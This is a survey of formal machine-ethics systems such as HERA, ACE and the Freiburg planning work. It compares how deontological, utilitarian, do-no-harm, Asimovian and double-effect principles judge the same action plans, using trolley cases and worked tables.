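# Comparing ethical principles in formal machine-ethics systems on the same action plans

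## What does it mean to judge one plan by several ethical principles?

Machine ethics, a field between computer science and moral philosophy, studies how to build machines whose decisions take account of right and wrong. In its formal systems, designers write an ethical principle as a rule of logic and separately describe what an agent can do and what would follow from it. A program then computes whether the rule allows a given course of action. Because the rule and the description are separate, the designers can replace the rule and run the same case again. Both rules are then applied to exactly the same description, including every number in it, whereas two philosophers who disagree about an example may be imagining slightly different versions of it.

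### Written rules and learned judgements

Researchers usually sort machine-ethics systems by where their moral knowledge comes from. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) follows a division that Allen, Smit and Wallach proposed in 2005. Top-down systems translate an existing ethical theory into a form a machine can use. Bottom-up systems learn from examples that people have marked as right or wrong, and hybrids combine the two approaches. Formal systems of the kind described above belong at the top-down end.

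Delphi is an example of the opposite approach. In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) trained this language model on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations, most of them from educated, white crowdworkers in the United States. Delphi classifies killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. It learned these distinctions from examples, not from hand-written rules. Its output matched the crowdworkers' labels on 92.8% of the examples held back from training. Nobody can replace Delphi's ethical principle without also changing how it interprets situations, because training produced both together.

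Jiang and colleagues chose this approach because hand-written rules have a poor record in AI at handling the variety of real situations, and because a researcher who picks a few principles gives a lot of weight to personal values. They also concede that a model of this kind can absorb the prejudices its crowd shares. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) takes up a more philosophical objection from earlier work, that a record of people's moral judgments does not by itself establish what anyone ought to do.

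Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Machine Ethics*, credit logic-based systems with transparency and traceability, but point out that someone has to encode every relevant piece of information by hand, so the systems work best in small, well-defined settings. This limitation is serious for a robot working in a hospital, but it matters much less for comparing principles, because the cases can be as small as one likes and the aim is to see exactly what each principle implies.

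### The parts of an action description

*Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) takes its descriptions from automated planning, the branch of AI in which a program searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. It defines a planning task as a tuple Π = ⟨V, A, s₀, s*⟩, which consists of a set of variables, a set of actions, a starting state and a goal. An earlier workshop version of the paper (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2018) illustrates these parts with an example that has no moral content, in which a robot has to serve tea to Alice and Bob.

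The description has four true-or-false variables: whether Bob wants tea, whether Alice wants tea, whether Bob has tea and whether Alice has tea. A fact is a variable with a value, such as "Bob has tea = false". A state gives every variable a value, so there are sixteen possible states. All four variables are false in the starting state.

An action consists of a precondition and an effect. Serving Bob has the precondition that Bob wants tea and the effect that Bob has tea. Serving Alice works the same way. Announcing tea has no precondition, and its effect is that both of them want tea. Effects can also be conditional, so the same action can change different things in different states. For example, flipping a lever moves it left if it was on the right, and right if it was on the left.

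The goal specifies only the facts that must hold at the end. In this example, Bob and Alice must both have tea. A plan is a sequence of the agent's actions in which each action is possible when its turn comes and the last state satisfies the goal. The sequence "announce, serve Bob, serve Alice" is a plan, but it would not be one without the announcement, because neither of them wants tea at the start. In the moral cases, the goal is also the only part of the description that records what the agent intends.

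Lindner and colleagues model changes that happen without the agent as exogenous events. They write these events in the same form as actions but give them fixed time points, at which they occur automatically if their preconditions hold. In each step, the agent's action takes effect before any event that is due. The agent can always wait by choosing the empty action, which has no precondition and no effect. Waiting takes up a step, and events can still occur during it.

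So far this is ordinary planning, and it is enough to predict what will happen. It is not enough to judge it. A planner would find a plan that kills someone by the same search that finds the tea plan, because nothing in the variables, actions or goal distinguishes a death from a cup of tea. Lindner and colleagues therefore add a function u, which assigns a number to each of the agent's actions and to each fact. A negative number means morally bad, zero means neutral and a positive number means good. They allow any real number, and not only −1, 0 and 1, because a utilitarian rule has to weigh degrees of good and bad. The value of a whole state is the sum over the facts that hold in it:

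u(s) = Σ u(v = d), for every fact v = d that holds in s.

Exogenous events carry no label. A runaway trolley does nothing wrong, and only the facts it leaves behind count.

Actions and facts have separate labels by design. *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017), which introduced a software library for applying several principles to one situation, describes a care robot that persuades the elderly Mr Smith to exercise by falsely telling him it will end up in the junkyard if he doesn't. A modeller who thinks lying is bad because of the false belief it produces can put −1 on the fact that Mr Smith believes something false, while one who thinks lying is bad in itself can put −1 on the act. In the planning version, the two kinds of label need not agree. An action can be labelled 0 even if all of its effects are bad, since on a deontological view the worth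 of an act does not depend on its effects.

The sum covers only the final state, so it omits pain that ends earlier, unless the modeller adds a fact that becomes true when the harm occurs and stays true. Zhong and colleagues observe that the Freiburg work on plans assumes values for actions and facts without saying how to determine them. Every verdict on whether a principle permits a plan therefore depends on the values assigned.

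### The switch case and the footbridge case

Lindner and colleagues try out their principles on two versions of the trolley problem, which they trace to a 1967 paper by the philosopher Philippa Foot. In the switch case, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can pull a lever that diverts it to a sidetrack, where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, the only way to save the five is to push a big man off a bridge onto the track, where his body will stop the trolley and he will die.

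| | Switch case | Footbridge case |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | the one man, the five men, the trolley's position, the lever | the one man, the five men |
| Starting state | all six alive, trolley at its start, lever to the right | man on the bridge, five alive |
| Agent's action | pull: moves the lever to the other side | push: possible only while the man is on the bridge; he is then dead on the track |
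| Exogenous event | trolley advances at times 1 and 2 | trolley advances at time 1 |
| Label of the action | 0 | −1 |
| Labels for the one man | +1 alive, −1 dead | +1 on the bridge, −1 dead on the track |
| Labels for the five men | +5 alive, −5 dead | +5 alive, −5 dead |
| Goal | the five are alive | the five are alive |

In the switch case, the trolley's first advance takes it onto whichever track the lever selects, and its second kills whoever is there. The bystander has to pull the lever at time 0, because the lever no longer affects the trolley once it has left its starting point. If she pulls it, the final state is worth −1 + 5 = 4, and if she does nothing, it is worth 1 − 5 = −4.

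The footbridge case has the same two totals as the sidetrack case. The −1 on pushing is not counted, because it belongs to an action and the totals include only facts. The cases differ in that label and in their causal structure. On the sidetrack, the trolley kills the one man as an exogenous event, while on the bridge his death is a direct effect of the agent's own action. The formal description of the footbridge case, which is all a formal principle can use, is also sparser than the story. It has no variable for the trolley and no line about a body stopping it. The whole mechanism of the collision is reduced to one condition, that the trolley's advance kills the five if the man is still on the bridge.

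### Acts, outcomes and what the agent caused

The principles differ first in which part of the description they use. *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations*, a 2022 paper on robots that explain their decisions, compares three of them, each representing a type.

Rules about acts depend only on the labels of the agent's actions. If a plan includes a lie and the modeller has marked lying as bad, the plan fails, whatever good comes of it. The Freiburg systems call this deontology, though it is a thin version of what philosophers mean by the term. Tolmeijer and colleagues give the example of John, who wants to deceive Sally about the shortest way to work but is misinformed and so tells her the truth. A Kantian would call his action wrong because of the intention behind it, but under a rule that checks only the labels on acts, he has simply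 made a true statement. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* tries to close part of this gap with a logic that evaluates an action together with the agent's purpose in doing it.

Rules about outcomes depend on the labels of facts. The utilitarian rule requires that no other state the agent could have reached be better than the plan's final state, regardless of how the agent got there. Such a rule needs a prior view of what makes a state good, and consequentialists disagree about that. *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2017) mentions well-being, the welfare of others, self-interest and respect for rights as candidates. In the trolley encodings, the number of lives determines which state is better.

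Other rules also concern bad facts in the final state, but count against the plan only those that the agent caused, so they separate doing harm from allowing it. To apply them, the system needs an account of causation as well as the labels. On the Freiburg account, which is counterfactual, an action causes a harm if the harm would not have happened without the action. One variant of these rules allows harm as a side effect but not as a means to the goal. Another, based on Asimov's first law of robotics, also forbids allowing harm that the agent could have prevented. The principle of double effect combines a rule about acts with conditions on the agent's goal, on harm as a means and on the balance of good and bad.

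### Why the whole plan

Philosophers mostly state ethical principles for a single action, and most earlier systems did the same. But a planner makes many choices about which actions to include, and Lindner and colleagues argue that judging each action in isolation can give the wrong result, for example when an early loss is necessary for a larger gain later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the present state is worth 0, a first action lowers this to −2, and a second action, possible only after the first, raises it to 10. A utilitarian check on the first action alone would reject it, since doing nothing leaves the value at 0. The agent could then never reach the state worth 10, which a utilitarian should want. A utilitarian check on the whole plan would compare 10 with the values of the alternatives, so the early loss would not by itself rule the plan out.

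A utilitarian who looks ahead from the first action to what it makes possible is already judging plans. Inspecting single actions can also miss what causes a harm, because two actions may together cause a harm that neither would have caused alone. Judging plans instead of single actions makes no difference only for the rule about acts, under which a plan passes if each of its actions would pass separately.

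### Changing one thing at a time

Judging one plan by several ethical principles means keeping the plan's description fixed, applying each principle in turn, and recording whether the plan is permissible under it. *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans*, a 2020 paper that builds on the Freiburg approach, explains that this is technically easy because each principle is a formula, and checking a plan means evaluating that formula over the plan.

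Berreby and colleagues developed the same idea more fully. Their framework has four models: one of actions and events, one of causation, one of the good and one of the right. The first two contain no ethics. Researchers can examine what one model contributes by replacing it and keeping the others constant. Berreby and colleagues wanted to avoid a problem in an earlier logic program by Pereira and Saptawijaya, which had a rule against intentional killing but required the programmer to state for each action whether its result was an intentional killing. When the description already includes the moral conclusion, applying the rule involves little reasoning, and we learn very little by comparing rules.

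In the Freiburg encodings, the −1 on pushing is a moral opinion that the modeller entered by hand. Because moral labels like this one are part of the description, holding the description fixed also fixes the theory of what is good, whereas Berreby and colleagues can vary that theory separately. If two principles disagree about the same plan in the Freiburg set-up, the disagreement must therefore come from the principles themselves, including whatever notion of causation they use. If a single principle treats the lever and bridge cases differently, the difference must come from their descriptions.

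Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel suggest three practical reasons for judging a plan by several principles. A plan that satisfies several principles might be acceptable to more people, a robot could hesitate and ask a human when its principles conflict, and different principles could give robots different personalities. The first reason needs some caution because principles that use the same labels are not independent. If the labels are wrong, all the verdicts may be wrong.

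The two courses of action to record for each trolley case are acting (pulling the lever or pushing, depending on the case) and doing nothing. Doing nothing is not a plan by the strict definition, because the five die and the goal fails. Lindner and colleagues still judge it, calling it the empty plan. Without it, there would be no alternative to compare with pulling the lever or pushing.

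## Which principles have been implemented, and in which systems?

Researchers have written at least thirteen ethical principles as formal rules. Two groups, one in Freiburg and one in Paris, have done most of the work that applies several of these principles to the same case. Both wanted an alternative to programs in which the programmer supplied the moral verdict along with the case.

### Early programs

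Pereira and Saptawijaya wrote their 2007 trolley program in prospective logic, a form of logic programming in which an agent looks ahead to the results of its options. *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2015) reproduces the program's rules. In the switch case, the rules state that throwing the switch turns the trolley aside and that a person on the sidetrack then dies. A further rule labels this death "niKill", for a killing that is not intentional. In the footbridge case, the rules state that shoving a heavy person stops the train and results in a death, which the last rule labels "iKill", for an intentional killing. A constraint then excludes every option that contains an intentional killing, and a preference removes any remaining options that have worse consequences than others.

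Berreby and colleagues point out that the last footbridge rule requires only a human, a stopped train and a killing. These conditions don't establish that the killing is intentional, so the programmer could have labelled it either way. Every new case also needs a new program, even if it shares most of its features with an old one. The program lacks a general definition of a cause or a means that would apply to other cases, but their further objection that it has no account of causation is a little too strong, because its rules connect the shove to the death step by step.

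*Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues, 2022) criticises two other shortcuts. Some systems make the death an immediate effect of pulling the lever, which treats the bystander like someone who shoots the man. Others compare the states before and after the action and attribute every change to the agent. If a hitman shot one of the people on the track before the trolley was diverted, such a system would hold the bystander responsible for that death as well. Sarmiento and colleagues would describe the lever as affecting only the trolley's movement and let the program work out who dies, as the Freiburg encoding of the switch case does.

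The Paris group's first alternative, in 2015, put both trolley cases into one description, in which the agent can either throw the switch or push. The train runs on or crashes automatically, depending on the facts at the time. Berreby and colleagues wrote this in a version of the event calculus, a 1986 formalism for recording which events make which facts true or false. A separate layer contains the conditions of double effect, which the program applies to both actions. The program runs on a solver for answer set programming, a kind of logic programming in which people write rules and the solver finds the sets of conclusions consistent with them. The *Software* page of EthicAA, a French research project, lists the program for download.

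### HERA and causal agency models

HERA, the Freiburg software library, has a different way of describing a situation. Lindner and colleagues call it a causal agency model and define it as a tuple ⟨A, C, F, I, u, W⟩:

- A is a set of actions and C a set of consequences, each of which is either true or false.
- F contains an equation for each consequence, which determines whether it is true from the actions and the other consequences.
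- I lists what the agent intends with each action.
- u assigns a whole number to each action and consequence.
- W is the set of options, each of which consists of exactly one action.

The equations must not be circular, so the program can compute the consequences in order, starting with those that depend only on the action. The modeller enters the intentions by hand, but the agent can intend only consequences that the action influences.

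In the case of Mr Smith and the care robot, the equations form a chain in which the robot's lie gives him a false belief, the belief motivates him, the motivation makes him exercise, and the exercise makes him healthy. Health is worth 5, ill health −5 and the false belief −1, and the robot intends only his health. Under the utilitarian principle, the robot is permitted to lie and is not permitted to refrain, because lying yields −1 + 5 = 4 and refraining yields −5.

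The Pareto principle permits every option that no other option dominates, without adding up values. One option dominates another if it keeps all the other's good consequences, adds no bad ones and is better in at least one respect. Here lying adds a bad consequence, the false belief, and refraining loses a good one, his health, so neither dominates and both are permissible. Double effect forbids the lie because the false belief is the means to his health. If the modeller assigns the −1 to the act of lying instead of to the false belief, double effect still forbids the lie, but because the act is bad in itself.

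In another of HERA's examples, the Pareto principle does forbid an option. An overloaded boat will sink with all four people on board unless the crew throws the biggest person into the sea. He dies either way, so throwing him overboard saves the other three and makes nothing worse. It therefore dominates doing nothing, which the principle forbids. In the switch case, the principle permits both options because, whatever the bystander does, someone dies who would otherwise have lived.

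HERA also includes a do-no-harm principle, which the 2017 paper names but does not define. Its models have two limits that matter for comparing principles. First, each option is a single action, so HERA in this form cannot evaluate a plan. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel later moved to planning descriptions for that purpose. Second, the models do not represent people explicitly, so a principle cannot depend on whether the person harmed also gets something in return.

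### The Paris framework and ACE

By 2017 Berreby and colleagues in Paris had divided their system into four models: action, causation, the good and the right. Each model passes on its results.

The action model takes a starting situation, a specification of events and the action under test, and produces a trace of which events occur and which facts hold at each point in time. The causal model links the entries in this trace. A fact is a consequence of an event that made it true, and an event is a consequence of a fact that was a precondition for it, provided both came about. Together, these links form the chain of events that follows from an action.

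The model of the good assigns a weight to each event based on values, such as helpfulness, or rights, such as the right to life. The weight depends on how many people the event affects, how much each group counts and how important the value or right is. The model of the right contains the principles and sorts the actions into permissible and impermissible under each of them. A purely deontological principle needs no model of the good. For the other principles, changing this model can change the verdicts. In the group's medical example, replacing helpfulness with the right to life changes four of the 24 verdicts.

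Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia found in *Cadre déclaratif modulaire d’évaluation d’actions selon différents principes éthiques*, a French journal version from 2018, that running the separate models one after another was 8 to 14 times faster on their examples than merging them into one program. They add that an outside procedure could replace a model, with a planner handling the events, for example, or a Bayesian method handling the causes.

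The 2017 system tests one action at a time. In *Event-Based and Scenario-Based Causality for Computational Ethics*, Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2018) extended the action model to plans that can include omissions. They define an omission as an agent not performing an action it could perform. An omission leaves the world as it was, but it counts as a cause of whatever the action would have ended, so someone who fails to turn off a light causes it to stay on. The group needed to model omissions because people can be to blame for what they do not do, such as choosing not to rescue a drowning child.

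Bourgne, Sarmiento and Ganascia built these extensions into the ethical assessment itself in *ACE modular framework for computational ethics* (2021). ACE stands for Action-Causality-Ethics, and its ethical layer contains both the good and the right. It evaluates plans as well as actions, and it allows several agents and simultaneous events. The 2015 program allowed at most one automatic event at each point in time, so it could not represent two factories polluting a lake at once.

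*Éthique et causalité* (Bourgne, 2023) describes how ACE implements ethical principles. For act utilitarianism, the program collects all the consequences of an action from the causal trace, assigns each a utility, and permits the actions with the highest total. Under the rule against using harm as a means, an action is impermissible if it causes a bad event that in turn causes a good one. This rule serves the same purpose as Pereira and Saptawijaya's two labels, and it applies to any case for which the program has a causal trace.

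The later systems leave the programmer less to decide for each case, but some of the moral input is still written by hand. Berreby and colleagues' version of Kant's formula needs a statement of what each action aims at, and they concede that their framework handles intention only implicitly. In HERA, the modeller lists the intentions.

### The inventory

The table shows which principles each of the four systems contains. "Freiburg plans" is the 2019 work by Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel.

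| | Impermissible if | Paris (2017) | ACE (2021) | HERA (2017) | Freiburg plans (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Formal language* | | answer set programming | answer set programming | formulas over causal agency models | formulas over planning tasks |
| *Judges* | | single actions | actions and plans | single actions | plans |
| Codes of conduct | it causes something the code prohibits | yes | – | – | – |
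| Deontology | it includes an action that is bad in itself | – | – | – | yes |
| Kant's end in itself | it affects people in a way that is not its aim | yes | yes | – | – |
| Double effect | the act is bad in itself, harm is the aim or the means, or the good does not justify the harm | yes | rule on means (2023) | yes | yes |
| Act utilitarianism | an alternative is better overall | yes | yes | yes | yes |
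| Rule utilitarianism | it falls under a rule that does more harm than good | yes | – | – | – |
| Benefits against costs | its bad consequences outweigh its good ones | yes | yes | – | – |
| Least bad consequence | its worst consequence is worse than that of an alternative | yes | – | – | – |
| Pareto principle | an alternative dominates it | – | – | yes | – |
| Ban on purely harmful acts | it has bad consequences and no good ones | yes | – | – | – |
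| Do-no-harm | leaving out some of its actions would have avoided a harm | – | – | named only | yes |
| Do-no-instrumental-harm | it uses harm as a means to the goal | – | – | – | yes |
| Asimov's first law | harm remains that an available plan would have prevented | – | – | – | yes |

Two published lists, one by Sarmiento and colleagues and one by Zhong and colleagues, cover many of the same principles and systems, but neither is fully reliable. Both attribute the principle of least bad consequence to the 2017 HERA paper, which does not contain it. For double effect, Zhong and colleagues list only the 2015 Paris paper and a 2017 system by Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, although HERA and the 2017 Paris framework also implement it. Neither list includes do-no-harm.

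Some of the definitions are also imprecise. Sarmiento and colleagues say an action is impermissible under the Pareto principle if an alternative has better good consequences or less bad ones. Read literally, this would forbid doing nothing in the switch case, but HERA permits it. They describe rule utilitarianism as comparing rules, but the Paris program checks only whether a single rule's total effect is negative.

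Several systems outside the table implement one or two of the same principles. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord express double effect in a logic of duties, beliefs and events. Berreby and colleagues consider this version as general as their own from 2015. They object, however, that an agent cannot use the logic to reason about whether an action is permissible, because permissibility depends on a notion of proof that the language cannot express. Limarga and colleagues (2024), whom Zhong and colleagues discuss, apply act utilitarianism and least bad consequence to plans. Vanderelst and Winfield programmed a physical robot to follow all three of Asimov's laws, which, unlike most of these principles, are meant only for robots.

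In *How ethical frameworks answer to ethical dilemmas*, Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier also aim to compare principles, using a formal model they had not yet implemented. They apply consequentialism, deontology and double effect to the same decisions, and under each principle a decision can be "acceptable", "unacceptable" or "undetermined". Given two options, their consequentialist rule makes one acceptable only if both its good and its bad effects are preferable to the other's. If neither option meets this condition, both are undetermined.

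### What is thinly represented

None of the four systems in the table includes virtue ethics, which judges an action by whether a person of good character would do it. Bonnemains and colleagues leave it out because virtues such as honesty and bravery are complex human properties that are hard to attribute to a machine. Zhong and colleagues report a rise in virtue-based systems in recent years, but these systems interpret the theory in very different ways. Svegliato and colleagues let a machine do what a human expert, treated as a moral exemplar, has done. Thornton and colleagues give a vehicle a "character" that depends on its role, so an ambulance with a patient in danger may run a red light. Bench-Capon treats virtues as preferences between values.

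Another difficulty in comparing virtue ethics with other principles on the same plan is that an action description contains nothing about the agent's character or past conduct. A modeller would have to add this information before a rule about virtue could apply.

Kant's other well-known formula, that one should act only on maxims one could will as a universal law, has a similar problem, because the program would first have to construct the maxim behind the action. W. D. Ross's theory of prima facie duties has no fixed ranking to encode, because duties such as fidelity, gratitude and justice can outweigh one another depending on the situation. When Anderson and colleagues implemented the theory in 2005, they had to hypothesise the relations between the duties from intuitions about cases. Particularists reject universal moral principles altogether, so a programmer has no general rule to encode.

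## How do rules about duty, outcomes and caused harm judge a whole plan?

Four of the six principles in the Freiburg work on plans, the deontological, utilitarian, do-no-harm and Asimovian principles, can be defined without the notion of a means to an end. Lindner and colleagues define each as a condition on a plan π = ⟨a₀, …, aₙ₋₁⟩, a sequence of n actions by the agent, and on its final state sₙ. If the condition holds, the plan is permissible under that principle.

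### The deontological principle

A plan is permissible under the deontological principle if and only if

u(aᵢ) ≥ 0 for every i = 0, …, n − 1.

No action in the plan may have a negative label. Pulling the lever is permissible because its label is 0, but pushing the man is not, because its label is −1. In their 2018 workshop version, Lindner and colleagues treat inaction as neutral, so doing nothing is permissible in both trolley cases.

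The principle can express prohibitions but not duties to act. Suppose a modeller thinks a bystander has a duty to rescue people, so doing nothing should count as wrong. A negative label on the empty action would not express this duty, because the empty action is the same in every situation. The label would also rule out every plan in which the agent waits for a moment.

The size of a label doesn't matter either. Pushing would fail with a label of −0.1 just as it does with −1, and no number of good actions elsewhere in the plan could make up for it.

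### The utilitarian principle

A plan is permissible under the utilitarian principle if and only if

u(sₙ) ≥ u(s′) for every reachable state s′.

In both trolley cases, only the facts about people have values other than zero, so the sums are short.

| | The one man | The five men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | +1 | +5 | 6 |
| After pulling or pushing | −1 | +5 | 4 |
| After doing nothing | +1 | −5 | −4 |

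Since 4 is greater than −4, pulling and pushing are permissible and doing nothing is not. The totals are the same on the sidetrack and on the bridge, so the utilitarian principle gives the same result in both cases.

The starting state, in the top row of the table, does not count as "reachable". If it did, its total of 6 would be higher than any the agent can bring about, and no plan would pass. Lindner and colleagues explain that the trolley advances whatever the agent does, so the only states to compare are those that result from acting at time 0 or from not acting. In the switch case, the bystander could also pull the lever at other times, but this adds no new totals. Pulling only at time 1 is too late and gives −4. Pulling at both times gives 4, because the trolley is already on the sidetrack by the second pull.

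The comparison also includes states in which the agent's goal fails. If the best reachable state is one of these, every plan that achieves the goal but ends in a worse state is impermissible. *Formalisation and Evaluation of Properties for Consequentialist Machine Ethics*, by Limarga, Song and colleagues, compares only plans that reach the goal and permits the best of them. If all of these plans have very bad outcomes, this version still permits the least bad one, while the Freiburg version may permit none. In the trolley cases, both versions permit pulling and pushing, because the goal holds in the better outcome.

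### Do-no-harm and the deletion test

The do-no-harm principle concerns only the bad facts in the final state. A plan is permissible if and only if, for every fact v = d that holds in sₙ and has u(v = d) < 0, the fact v = d also holds in the final state of every plan π′ that results from replacing a subset of π's actions with the empty action. A harm therefore counts against the plan if leaving out some part of the plan would have avoided it. The test works as follows:

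1. Run the plan and list the bad facts in its final state. If there are none, the plan passes.
2. Choose some of the plan's actions and replace each of them with the empty action. Keep the others in their places.
3. Run this reduced plan from the starting state. If the precondition of a remaining action no longer holds, skip that action.
4. Check the bad facts from step 1. If any of them no longer holds, the plan fails.
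5. Otherwise, repeat the test with a different choice of actions. The plan passes only if every bad fact remains under every choice.

Later actions often depend on earlier ones, so without skipping, removing one action would often make the rest of the plan impossible to run and leave no final state to inspect. *Moral Planning* (Benninger, 2018), a student project at Freiburg that implemented the test, replaces each skipped action with the empty action, so time passes and events still occur on schedule. Lindner and colleagues' formula instead copies the previous state, which, taken literally, would cancel any event due in that step.

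Pulling the lever leaves one bad fact, the death of the man on the sidetrack. Pulling is the plan's only action, so it is the only one the test can remove. Without it, the trolley stays on the main track and the man lives, so pulling is impermissible. The five deaths in the reduced plan do not affect this result, because the test checks only whether the original harms disappear, not whether new ones replace them. Pushing is impermissible for the same reason.

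The deontological principle also forbids pushing. Lindner and colleagues point out in the workshop version that it does so because pushing someone is wrong in itself, while do-no-harm forbids the push because it causes a death. If the modeller changed the label on pushing from −1 to 0, the deontological principle would permit it, but do-no-harm would still forbid it.

Doing nothing always passes do-no-harm. Replacing actions with empty ones does not change a plan that contains only empty actions, so every harm in its final state remains. Doing nothing would therefore pass even if the agent could have saved all five men without harming anyone.

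### Why the test has to try every subset

Asking what would have happened if the agent had done nothing is enough to test a single action, but not a plan with several. Suppose a basement is flooded at the start, the flooding is labelled −1, and a robot has the goal of opening two valves. Its plan is to pump the basement dry, open valve A and then open valve B. Opening either valve is enough to flood the basement again.

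The plan ends with a flooded basement, and leaving out any single action does not change that. The basement stays flooded without the pump, and if only one valve is left out, the other still floods it. Doing nothing also leaves the basement flooded, because it was flooded at the start. Of the eight possible versions of the plan, only the one that keeps the pump and leaves out both valves ends with a dry basement. A test that removed actions one at a time, or that only compared the plan with inaction, would not find this version. The number of versions doubles with every added action, and Benninger counts 4,194,304 for a plan with 22 actions.

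It is debatable whether the robot's plan should fail, since nobody is worse off than at the start. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge this for plans that remove a harm and then bring it back, but they want to forbid such plans because, once the harm is gone, bringing it back does real damage. The robot's plan would pass Limarga and colleagues' No New Harm principle, which counts only harms that were absent at the start.

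One of Benninger's examples shows a less appealing consequence of the Freiburg choice. It adds a railway track to Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a player pushes crates onto marked squares. One crate starts on the track, and a train is due at time 3. The plan is to move right twice and then push a different crate upwards onto its goal. The player never touches the crate on the track, and the train hits it. If the player leaves out the first move, the same upward push happens one square further left and moves the crate on the track out of the way in time.

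The deletion test therefore counts the crash as avoidable harm and forbids the plan. Benninger treats this as the correct result. But few people would say the plan caused the crash, since it would also have happened if the player had stood still. The name "do no harm" is slightly misleading, because the principle can also forbid a plan for failing to prevent a harm if carrying out only part of the plan would have prevented it by luck.

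Benninger's planner could not detect this at first because its description had a separate action for each pair of neighbouring squares. Without the first move, the second was impossible, so the test skipped it and the push. Using a single "move right" action, whose effect depends on where the player is standing, solved the problem.

*Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* does not use subsets. In its version of do-no-harm, a plan causes a bad fact if the fact holds at the end and is listed as an effect of some action in the plan. This is much simpler to check and gives the same verdicts on pulling the lever and on refraining, but only because the paper's description makes the one man's death a direct effect of pulling, which is the shortcut that Sarmiento and colleagues criticised. In the Freiburg description, pulling changes only the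 position of the lever, so under the simpler test the agent would have caused no harm and the pull would be permitted.

### The Asimovian principle

*The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) cites Isaac Asimov's first law as forbidding robots to injure people or let them come to harm by failing to act. Do-no-harm corresponds roughly to the part about injury. The Asimovian principle covers both parts because it compares the plan with everything else the agent could have done, not only with reduced versions of the same plan. Under this principle, a plan is permissible if and only if, for every fact v = d that holds in sₙ and has u(v = d) < 0, no alternative plan has a final state without v = d.

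Pulling the lever fails because the man on the sidetrack dies and would have lived if the bystander had done nothing. Doing nothing also fails, because the five die and pulling the lever would have saved them. The same reasoning rules out both pushing and not pushing in the bridge case, so no course of action is permissible in either case.

This happens because the principle considers each harm separately. A plan is impermissible if any alternative avoids one of its harms, even if that alternative causes a much worse one. Only the sign of each number matters, so no plan would be permissible even if pulling the lever saved five million people.

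In a less extreme example from Limarga and colleagues, a robot in a burning building can extinguish the fire, evacuate the employees or call the fire department. The employees get injured unless the robot evacuates them immediately, and the damage to the building grows the longer the fire burns. When both injuries and damage count as harms, their version of the Asimovian principle, called Harm Avoidance, permits no plan, because whichever task the robot does first, it leaves a harm that the opposite order would have avoided. Their utilitarian principle always permits at least one plan, because at least one must have the highest value.

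### Which alternatives count

Doing nothing is not strictly a plan because it misses the goal, and the Asimovian verdict depends on whether it still counts as an alternative. If only sequences that reach the goal counted, every alternative to pulling the lever would also save the five and kill the one, so his death would be unavoidable and pulling would be permissible.

Lindner and colleagues' verdict that nothing passes therefore requires "alternative plan" to include action sequences that miss the goal. Their procedure for checking the principle supports this broader reading. For each harm in the final state, it gives a planner a new task in which avoiding that harm replaces the agent's original goal.

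Limarga and colleagues use the narrow reading, since all the plans they compare reach the goal. If the goal is to save the five, Harm Avoidance would permit both pulling and pushing, although it expresses nearly the same moral idea as the Freiburg principle that forbids both. The verdicts differ only because of what the agent could have done instead. On the narrow reading, we can judge how the agent reaches its goal but not the goal itself. That seems to fit Asimov's law poorly, since the law puts avoiding harm to humans before obeying orders.

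The paper on robot explanations removes the ambiguity by adding an explicit action called "refrain" and setting the goal to a neutral fact, "done", which becomes true whether the agent pulls or refrains. Doing nothing is then a plan like any other, and both readings give the same result. However, the goal no longer records that the agent wants to save the five, and principles that depend on the agent's aims need this information.

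### The Asimovian principle implies do-no-harm

Lindner and colleagues prove that every plan that is permissible under the Asimovian principle is also permissible under do-no-harm. Take a plan π that passes the Asimovian principle. If its final state contains no bad facts, it passes do-no-harm immediately. Otherwise, let v = d be any bad fact in the final state. Because π passes the Asimovian principle, no alternative leads to a final state without v = d. Every reduced version of π, with some actions replaced by empty ones, is itself one of these alternatives. So v = d also holds at the end of every reduced version, which is exactly what do-no-harm requires. ∎

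The proof also depends on the broad reading of "alternative plan", since a reduced version of a plan often misses the goal. On the narrow reading, the result would be false, because pulling the lever would pass the Asimovian principle but fail do-no-harm.

A plan that passes do-no-harm can still fail the Asimovian principle, on either reading, when another plan that reaches the goal would prevent the harm. For example, doing nothing about the trolley passes do-no-harm but fails the Asimovian principle, because pulling the lever would save the five and also achieve the goal.

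| | Deontological | Utilitarian | Do-no-harm | Asimovian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch: pull | permissible | permissible | impermissible | impermissible |
| Switch: do nothing | permissible | impermissible | permissible | impermissible |
| Footbridge: push | impermissible | permissible | impermissible | impermissible |
| Footbridge: do nothing | permissible | impermissible | permissible | impermissible |

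The utilitarian and do-no-harm principles give opposite verdicts in every row. Only the deontological principle treats pulling and pushing differently, and it does so because the modeller labelled pushing −1. Each of the three principles that consider outcomes gives the same verdict on both, even though the two cases have different causal structures.

### Harm that is over by the end

The utilitarian, do-no-harm and Asimovian principles check for harm only in the final state, so they can permit a plan that hurts someone along the way if the harm is gone by the end. Weld and Etzioni had already distinguished two kinds of constraint in 1994. Their "dont-disturb" constraint applies after every step and forbids the agent from making a condition false if it held at the start. It overrides the agent's goal, so a program that has to free up disk space must refuse if the only way to do so is to delete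 files that have no backup. Their "restore" constraint applies only at the end, and the goal takes priority over it. A program may uncompress files while it works, as long as it compresses them again afterwards if it can.

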